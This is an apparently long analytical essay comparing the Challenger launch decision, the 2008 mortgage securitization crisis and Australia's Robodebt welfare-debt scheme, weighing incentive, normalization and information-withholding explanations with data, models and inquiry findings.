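Thiokol built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the metal and opened the joints slightly, so the rings had to spring outward within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas in. Cold makes rubber stiffer. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said sealing a joint with a cold ring was like trying to shove a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

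The Rogers Commission traces the warnings to 1977, when a pressure test showed the joint opening where Thiokol had predicted it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned away part of a ring. By the end of 1982, Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and it listed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Marshall's managers still treated the second ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

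Cold became a particular concern in January 1985, after a launch in which the joints between segments were at 53°F, the coldest yet. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two of the joints and left soot behind that ring. Thiokol then squeezed rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

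In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a failure in one of these joints would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to fix the seals, but it got little support. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with the team, began a report with the word "HELP!"

### The evening of January 27

NASA had called off the January 27 launch because of crosswinds. The forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F. Ebeling gathered his colleagues, and Thiokol spoke to Marshall by phone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not tell Aldrich.

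In a second call, at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers presented their charts. Lund recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, because nobody had flown with colder ones. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the 53°F flight had left much more soot.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the data did not justify a delay. By his own account, he also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He doubted that anyone at Thiokol in Utah heard the remark about April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

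Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. When Thiokol announced this at about 11 p.m., Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

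Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that his level of management had resolved the matter. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center. NASA launched at 11:38 a.m., with the joints at about 31°F. The Rogers Commission found that a joint in the right booster had failed.

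### Pressure from a customer

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is an incentive explanation. According to Retro Report, NASA was under pressure to launch often because it and Congress had decided that the shuttle could pay for itself by carrying cargo. Thiokol depended on its contract with NASA, and Boisjoly felt that his managers were under a lot of pressure that night.

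Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, but this is weak evidence because he had an obvious reason to deny giving in to a customer. A better objection to blaming pressure is that NASA, under the same pressure, had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the later loss of another shuttle, adds that NASA sometimes stopped flying for months to correct problems it recognized as deadly. But there were written limits for crosswinds and none for the temperature of the joints, so pressure may matter most when people can still dispute the danger.

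Thiokol also stood to lose far more from an accident than from a delay. Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem. A wish to please NASA therefore explains the reversal only if the managers thought a disaster was unlikely or gave the risk little thought.

Lund gave a different explanation. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. Lund said that his team somehow came to believe that evening that it had to prove the booster would fail, which it could not do. By his account, he noticed the switch only days later. A demanding customer could have caused this confusion even if no manager decided to take a risk for the sake of the contract.

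Marshall's reason for not telling Aldrich is also unclear. Managers who wanted to launch had a reason to keep quiet, as in the models of strategic communication, but they may also have believed that the argument was over. Marshall's earlier record makes an innocent explanation harder to accept. In July 1985, after hot gas had burned through a ring in a nozzle joint, Mulloy put a formal constraint on future launches and then waived it for every flight. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to Aldrich's level, but according to the Rogers Commission, Aldrich and Moore did not know about this one.

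In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the O-ring problem even though he was still working on a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. The final reviews did not mention the O-ring problem.

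### How damage came to look normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan spent a decade studying the decision. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book of the same name, explains that she thought NASA had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the view that managers knowingly took a deadly risk to keep to a schedule.

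In a chapter of a NASA (2006) spaceflight history, Vaughan describes how this happened. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings. When some occurred anyway, engineers studied it, calculated that the rings could tolerate more, and approved the next flight. That decision became a precedent. Flights without damage often followed flights with damage, so people thought they had fixed the problem. They dismissed the soot from January 1985 because they did not expect such cold weather again. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed to show the joint was working as predicted.

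The safety margins show how this worked. Engineers calculated in 1984 that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. They accepted that narrow margin, and later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Then a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches on a flight in April 1985. Marshall concluded that the ring had never sealed and that the leak test before launch had been too weak to reveal this, so it raised the test pressure. But higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas, and Marshall and Thiokol knew that such holes could cause erosion.

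The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round does not make the next any safer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that people who play Russian roulette know they may be about to die, while NASA's managers judged each launch to be safe. Feynman's comparison describes the flaw in the managers' reasoning well, but it is not evidence of what they believed.

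Vaughan's account explains how managers could sincerely believe in a safety margin that did not exist, but it explains less well why the same flights alarmed Boisjoly and Ebeling. The managers also did not follow all the rules, since they failed to report the launch constraint. Her account includes organizational causes as well as cognitive ones. Vaughan thinks tight budgets and schedules helped determine which problems NASA treated as routine, and PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), another summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered among isolated groups.

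### The flights without damage

A simpler cognitive explanation is that nobody analyzed the data properly. The Rogers Commission found that managers had looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings but had left out the undamaged flights. Comparing the two groups shows that damage was more common at low temperatures. Seven flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread fairly evenly, so cold seems to make no difference when only the damaged flights are considered.

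| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

The table leaves out one flight whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. Looking only at the damaged flights is the same mistake as studying the causes of government blunders without counting the policies that succeeded.

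The stronger leak test does not explain the link between cold and damage. All four cold flights took place after NASA began using it on these joints, which could have misled an analyst, but only two of the 11 warmer flights with the same test pressure had damage. Managers had a better reason to doubt the link, because Thiokol had fired three test motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without damaging the O-rings. But workers had assembled those motors horizontally and smoothed the putty by hand, which they could not do for a real flight.

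Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for not presenting their evidence more convincingly. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* goes further, stating that a chart Tufte drew would have saved the crew. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996) defends the engineers, who had asked for the data they needed to find the cause of the soot and never received it. They had also warned their managers and recommended against the launch. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the record supports him on the main point, since Thiokol's first recommendation was correct even without a good chart.

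Accounts also differ on who left out the undamaged flights. *Case study*, a university statistics text, blames the engineers, while the commission attributes the comparison to managers. Either way, people on both sides could have made a better comparison because they had the records of earlier flights.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley did so in 1989, using 23 earlier flights. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve for how the chance of damage changes with temperature. Each flight had six main O-rings in these joints, and 9 of the 138 had been damaged. If p is the chance of damage to one ring and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted curve is

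log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

This gives each ring about a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F, 26 percent at 53°F and 82 percent at 31°F, so the model predicts damage to about five of the six rings at Challenger's launch temperature. Damage would not necessarily cause a disaster, because the gas also had to get past the second ring. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13 percent at 31°F, and about 2 percent if the launch had waited for 60°F.

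These figures are very uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. Jackson's replication, which used 36°F, found a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.6 to 97.4 percent for the probability of damage to a single ring. The data could not show precisely how dangerous the launch was, but together with Thiokol's own tests, which showed that cold rubber recovered slowly, they gave good reason to wait.

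### If someone had known the risk

NASA's management had put the chance of a fatal shuttle accident at 1 in 100,000, so an estimate of 13 percent would have been shocking. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, which was worth doing unless the delay would have been more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. It is hard to see how a short delay could have been that bad.

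Hardy had said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the estimate did not have to convince Marshall, only to keep Thiokol's managers from changing their minds. Lund might have held firm if he had been able to give a number when Marshall challenged him. But Mulloy could have pointed to the wide range of uncertainty and the undamaged test motors. That uncertainty is a reason to wait if NASA requires proof that a launch is safe, but a reason to launch if it requires proof of danger.

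Telling Aldrich might have helped, too. The launch director testified that he would have waited if he had known about the 53°F limit, though this was easy to say after the accident. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure that the launch was safe because of ice on the pad, but he went ahead. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. Thiokol's first recommendation had been much clearer, so Aldrich might have reacted differently to it. Astronauts had the strongest reason to take the danger seriously, but John Young, the head of their office, called the joint "the secret seal" because nobody he knew of had heard about the problem.

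A correct estimate would probably have delayed this launch, but NASA would have found its implications for later launches harder to accept. If each flight carried a 2 percent risk of losing the shuttle, the chance of at least one loss in 24 flights would be about 38 percent. NASA would have had to consider grounding the shuttle until Thiokol redesigned the joint, which would have cost both organizations much more than waiting for a warmer day.

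### Columbia and the limits of reform

In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Managers decided during the flight that the foam was not a threat, despite engineers' concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended, but that later management decisions had undone them. Budget cuts had reduced NASA's oversight of its contractors even as it relied on them more.

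Like O-ring erosion, foam loss violated the design, and NASA came to accept it after repeated flights without disaster. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier cases and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's flight. They were also trying to meet a February 2004 launch date for a part of the International Space Station.

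The Columbia accident makes it harder to blame Challenger on a few bad managers or one misleading chart, since a similar failure happened 17 years later with a different part. It doesn't separate the effects of normalization from those of schedule pressure, because both had returned. However, the board found no series of worried memos about foam from before Columbia's flight like those Thiokol's engineers had written about O-rings. NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the beginning and treated it as routine maintenance. Normalization therefore seems to explain the years before Columbia better than managers ignoring repeated warnings does.

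However, the board's support for Vaughan's theory is not independent. According to NASA, she largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. The postponed deadlines and the lower status of the foam problem are documented, but another investigator might have given more weight to the schedule.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Private notes written before the launch would be more useful than testimony given after it. If Mulloy or Mason had written that the joint might well fail but that NASA could not wait, the case that pressure drove the decision would be much stronger. Notes showing real confidence in the second ring would support the normalization explanation, although pressure could have helped produce that confidence.

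An experiment could test the explanations more directly. Researchers could disguise the names and setting and give the evidence from that night to engineers with no stake in the outcome. Some would see data from every earlier flight and others only from the damaged ones. The researchers could also vary whether a customer wanted to launch and whether the engineers had previously approved flights with less damage. If the complete data led most of them to wait even when the customer wanted to launch, poor analysis would look like the main problem. If they chose to launch mainly when they had approved earlier damage, that would support Vaughan's explanation. The experiment could not reproduce the fear of losing a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would probably understate the effect of pressure.

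## The mortgage crash of 2008 and the bankers' own houses

Private notes from before the Challenger launch would help show what NASA's managers believed. The bankers who packaged American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis unintentionally left similar evidence of their beliefs when they bought and sold their own homes.

Before the crisis, lenders often sold mortgages soon after making them. An investment bank would buy and pool thousands of these loans, then sell investors securities funded by the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitization. The lender and the bank earned their money when they sold the loans, while investors bore much of the loss if borrowers later stopped paying. On the incentive explanation, bankers kept selling bad loans because they would collect their fees and bonuses long before the losses came. If so, we would expect many of them to have seen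 the danger, since they knew more about the loans than almost anyone.

### A bonus for hiding risk

Garicano and Rayo use a small model to show why a manager might knowingly accept a small chance of ruin. Suppose a trading desk can earn a certain $10 million a year, but its manager gets a $1 million bonus only if profit reaches $12 million. The manager can instead choose any gamble with an average profit of at most $10 million and a maximum loss of $88 million.

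The manager wants to reach $12 million as often as possible. Earning more than that doesn't increase the bonus. In a bad year the bonus is gone whatever the size of the loss, so the manager does best to make bad years disastrous but very rare. The best gamble therefore has only two outcomes, a profit of $12 million and a loss of $88 million. If p is the chance of the profit, then 12p − 88(1 − p) = 10, which gives p = 0.98.

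The manager now gets the bonus in 98 percent of years instead of never. The firm earns the same $10 million on average, but it pays almost $1 million a year in bonuses for nothing and has an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster in ten years. If a disaster would also destroy future business worth $50 million, the gamble costs the firm another $1 million a year on average.

The more the desk could lose in a disaster, the safer it would look. If it could lose $188 million, the chance of a good year would rise to 99 percent. Garicano and Rayo therefore treat steady, easy profits as a warning sign. In July 2007, by contrast, the regulator of the insurer AIG judged the credit risk in AIG's derivatives unit to be moderate, partly because the unit had never had a credit loss on its derivatives.

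The manager also has less reason to work hard. Suppose extra effort would raise average profit by $1 million. The effort would increase the chance of a bonus by one percentage point if the worst loss is $88 million, but by only half a point if it is $188 million.

Garicano and Rayo's manager knows the odds, but a manager who sincerely thought the $12 million was safe could make the same investments, collect the same bonuses and leave the firm with the same losses. The two managers differ in what they believe, which no one could learn from the accounts or the bonus plan.

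### Buying at the top

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether people in the securitization business knew that a crash was likely and close. They drew 400 names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and gave extra weight to the firms most prominent in the crisis. Most of the 400 were vice presidents or managing directors who traded or priced mortgage securities.

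The researchers compared the securitization managers with two groups of 400 people each. The first group was stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, which matters because a banker with a large bonus might buy a house regardless of what they thought of prices. The second group was lawyers outside real estate, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

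Cheng and colleagues looked everyone up in LexisNexis, a database of public records. They used deeds and tax assessments to work out when each person had bought and sold homes between 2000 and 2010, and often at what price. They could also see who had bought no homes, as a well-informed banker might have done.

House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30 percent by 2011. The table shows what homeowners in each group did in the last three years of the boom.

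| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

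The managers did not sell ahead of the crash, and in 2005 they bought clearly more than the analysts did. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. The managers were especially eager to buy in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much more than in New York. All three groups would have done better by not buying or selling any homes after 2000, but trading lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'.

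Bankers' own home purchases are a strong test of what they believed because a home is a large part of most people's wealth, even for well-paid bankers, and employers did not reward bankers for buying one. A banker who praises the housing market to clients may be lying, but has nothing to gain from overpaying for a second home. Even a banker who expected a crash but couldn't tell when it would come could have put off buying.

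Any managers who just wanted to enjoy their bonuses should still have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes if they had known the money would soon stop, and there is little sign that they did. When the crash came, managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought in the boom, and those who lost their jobs account for much of the difference. This suggests they had expected their high pay to last.

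A banker who saw only a small chance of a crash, like the manager in Garicano and Rayo's model, might still have bought a house, but would have had good reason to make a small down payment or to buy in a state where lenders can't easily pursue a borrower who defaults. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that bankers did either. The bankers' typical loan covered about 80 percent of the price, about the same as in the other groups.

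The study has important gaps. The managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Some may have bet against housing in financial markets, which would not appear in property records, although such bets were difficult and costly. A few managers could also have seen the crash coming without changing the average much, and anyone who saw it early may have left the business before the 2006 conference.

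It is also unclear whether the managers should have known better. In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitization managers had. The lawyers may have understood the market better or may just have been lucky, and a single crash is too little evidence to tell which.

### What the executives kept

Bank executives had much more at stake than one or two houses. Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, held shares worth $931 million at their peak and nothing after the bank went bankrupt in September 2008. Many commentators concluded that executives with so much to lose must have misjudged the risks.

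Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that this ignores the money the executives had already taken out of their firms. They added up the cash bonuses and share sales of the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had to sell itself cheaply in March 2008.

| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
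| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |

Both executive teams made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Fuld alone received about $523 million, having started with holdings worth about $301 million. Neither bank took back any bonuses. The executives could therefore gain from investments that produced high profits for several years, even if those investments later ruined the bank.

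Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since the executives could have sold many more shares in 2007. They also accept that an incentive to take excessive risks does not prove that anyone acted on it. The executives sold shares every year, as people often do when most of their wealth is in one company, so the sales are not evidence that they knew a collapse was coming.

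Two banks are also a small sample. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied whether 95 banks did better when their chief executives owned more shares. If weak incentives caused the losses, large shareholdings should have made chiefs more careful. Instead, banks did worse when their chiefs stood to gain more from a rise in the share price. For each standard deviation increase in that potential gain, a bank's stock return during the crisis was 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks whose chiefs had larger cash bonuses or more stock options did no worse.

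The bank chief executives mostly kept their shares and lost an average of $31.5 million on them, although the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reports that any of them had hedged against a fall. They conclude that the executives probably took risks they mistakenly thought were good for shareholders.

This counts against the idea that bank chiefs knowingly cheated their shareholders, but it does not rule out a conflict with creditors and the public. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and those other groups may bear the rest of a bank's losses. A chief with a large stake may therefore accept a gamble that suits shareholders but endangers depositors. Such a chief might still keep the shares, because someone who knowingly takes a 2 percent risk of ruin expects to avoid it.

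### False figures about the loans

The evidence of deception is much stronger for individual loans. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that 7 to 14 percent of loans came with false information about the borrower's equity, which is the value of the house minus the debt on it. These loans defaulted 70 percent more often than otherwise similar loans. All the reputable firms in the business sold securities containing them. The false information probably entered late in the chain between borrower and investor, so dishonest borrowers were not the only source.

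In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) found at least one sign of misreporting in about 48 percent of loans. Their figure is higher partly because they looked for more kinds of false information: an unreported second loan on the house, a false claim that the owner lived there, or an inflated appraisal. In two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second loan, the same lender had made both loans. That lender almost certainly knew about the second one, although the employee who prepared the figures for investors may not have.

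Later work on appraisals supports this. Kruger and Maturana's *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (2021) reports that 45 percent of appraisals for home purchases exactly equaled the purchase price and almost none were lower. Borrowers with high appraisals paid higher interest rates, but the prices of the securities barely reflected the extra risk, so lenders seem to have noticed a danger that investors missed or ignored. *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (UT News, 2020), a summary of Griffin's research, reports that many investment banks admitted in legal settlements to knowingly giving investors false figures.

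*Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, argues that the deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. A second post, *Misrepresentation or a Failure in Due Diligence* (2013), adds that investors distrusted the figures and still forecast default rates accurately. It suggests treating the errors as a measure of how carefully lenders checked their loans.

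Carelessness probably explains some of the misreporting. Yavas and Zhu, in *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, found second loans missing from the records of mortgages that lenders kept as well as those they sold. A lender gains nothing by deceiving itself about a loan it keeps. But incentives can also cause careless checking, because a lender that plans to sell a loan next month has little reason to pay for a thorough investigation.

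Executive pay does not explain the pattern well. In an earlier draft of their paper, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013) found that a firm's tendency to misreport loans was largely unrelated to its top managers' incentives. The pressure may have come from below top management. UT News notes that appraisers depended on lenders for business, and that rating agencies needed the investment banks as clients.

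People who knew the figures were false could still have expected house prices to keep rising. Suppose a borrower with a false income statement owes $200,000 on a house worth $200,000. If the price rises by 10 percent, a borrower who runs out of money can sell the house and repay the loan, so the lie costs investors nothing. If the price falls by 30 percent, selling the house covers only $140,000 of the debt. Someone who thought a national fall in prices was almost impossible could have seen the lie as harmless.

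The findings are consistent if different people knew different things. Some lenders, appraisers and underwriters handled false figures and must have known it. Most of the mid-level managers who priced the securities seem not to have expected a general crash, and the bank chiefs probably did not either. Deception hid how bad the pools of loans were, and mistaken confidence in house prices led people to underestimate the danger.

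### Believing what pays

The managers' confidence may have been both sincere and a result of their pay. Bankers whose income depended on rising house prices may have interpreted the housing data in their own favor, as participants did with the evidence in the lawsuit experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues.

One result in the home-purchase study fits this idea. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities for investors. Both groups worked in the same market, but the sellers had more to gain from believing in their product. People at the firms that did worst in the crisis also did worse with their homes than people at the firms that did best.

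The managers' beliefs could instead have shaped their careers, because optimists may choose jobs selling mortgage securities and rise fastest in reckless firms. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware. They cite an experiment with bank loan officers by Cole, Kanz and Klapper for the possibility that badly designed incentives distort beliefs. Researchers could get closer to an answer for Wall Street by checking whether people's own investments changed when they moved between jobs buying securities and jobs selling them.

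The answer affects which reforms would work. One common proposal is a clawback, which makes managers return bonuses if their investments later lose money. It should deter a manager who knowingly accepts a small chance of ruin, but a manager who believes the loss can't happen will make the same investment anyway. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn that paying bankers in shares they must hold for longer may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

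More information might not help much either if people have reasons to dismiss it. A risk officer who can veto a deal, and whose pay does not depend on it, could stop both a dishonest manager and a sincerely mistaken one. Garicano and Rayo cite Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), who found that banks with stronger risk management held fewer privately issued mortgage securities and had fewer bad loans during the crisis. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may not account for the whole difference.

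## Governments that hand decisions to machines: Australia's Robodebt and Albania's AI minister

Colleagues who want a deal can still put pressure on a risk officer with a veto. Software has no bonus or career to protect, so some governments have tried handing official decisions to machines. Australia automated the recovery of welfare debts in 2015, using a formula simple enough to work out by hand. In 2025, Albania announced that an AI system would take over public tenders. Officials still had to choose the rules, run the systems and pass on bad news about them, so what they knew and wanted still mattered.

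### Debts from an average

Australia's payments to students and unemployed people depend on what each person earns in a given fortnight, so a well-paid fortnight in March does not reduce a payment in October. But the tax office's records did not show earnings by fortnight. The Robodebt scheme divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. If this average was more than the person had reported to the welfare agency, the system could calculate an overpayment and demand the money back.

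Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose also the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Over the year she earns $26,000 (13 × $2,000), an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who actually earned $1,000 every fortnight would lose half of $900, or $450, and receive $50.

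| Per fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |

The formula therefore produces an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. She owes nothing.

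Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same all year. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the official inquiry, points out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The errors also didn't cancel out. People claim benefits when they are earning little, so their average over the year is usually higher than what they earned while claiming.

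Before Robodebt, officers who suspected an overpayment could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the proof themselves, sometimes for jobs from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. They were in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that a booster would fail.

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement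 the next year. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

### How the legal warning disappeared

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Some officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began.

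The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and devised the plan, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. In late 2014, Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law, which tied payments to fortnightly earnings, and that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received this advice in a briefing in February 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

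In between, Human Services had assured Social Services that it would not change how it assessed income. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated this exchange. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that he knew about the 2014 advice.

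More warnings followed once the letters went out. A tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. The department did not appeal, which kept the question from reaching a court whose ruling would have bound it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme. NACC found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

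Holmes concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he had recently been told that the plan needed legislation and did not ask why that had changed. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of her report. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five public servants. NACC (2026) announced on March 11 that two of them, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The two inquiries don't necessarily contradict each other, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question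 without being corrupt.

The corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson are not criminal convictions. The commission decided not to refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence, and a criminal court could not consider key admissions from the commission's investigation. According to Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, the commission first declined to investigate the referrals. That decision was overturned after an inspector found that the commission's head had ties to one of the six and had not properly stepped aside.

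### Keeping a superior in the dark

Garicano and Rayo's survey includes a model of subordinates who withhold compromising facts from a superior. A written legal opinion is hard information, so a subordinate can't easily present it as good news but can withhold it. The superior can infer the bad news from the subordinate's silence only if the superior knows that some proof exists.

Suppose officials bring a minister 100 plans, 70 lawful and 30 unlawful. A lawyer has identified the problem in writing for 20 of the unlawful plans, and nobody has noticed it in the other 10. Each lawful plan is worth 1 to the minister, and each unlawful plan is worth -2. The officials want every plan approved.

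If officials hand over the legal opinions, the minister rejects those 20 plans, approves the other 80 and gains 70 − 20 = 50. If they hide the opinions, all 100 plans look alike. Approving them all yields 70 − 60 = 10 and rejecting them all yields zero, so the minister does best to approve everything, even while suspecting that some of the paperwork is missing. One remedy is to require a written legal opinion with every plan, so that officials can no longer hide an opinion by pretending that nobody wrote one.

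Parts of Robodebt fit this well. The Cabinet proposal contained no sign of a legal problem, and ministers who had not seen the earlier briefing had no particular reason to suspect one. Like the minister in the example, the Ombudsman depended on officials to hand over evidence that would harm their own department.

But the officials Withnell misled were not his superiors, and he couldn't hide the advice from them because their own department had written it. He misled them about the plan itself, so that their objection no longer seemed to apply. Morrison doesn't fit the example either, because he had been told about the problem. He should have asked questions when the proposal suddenly needed no legislation.

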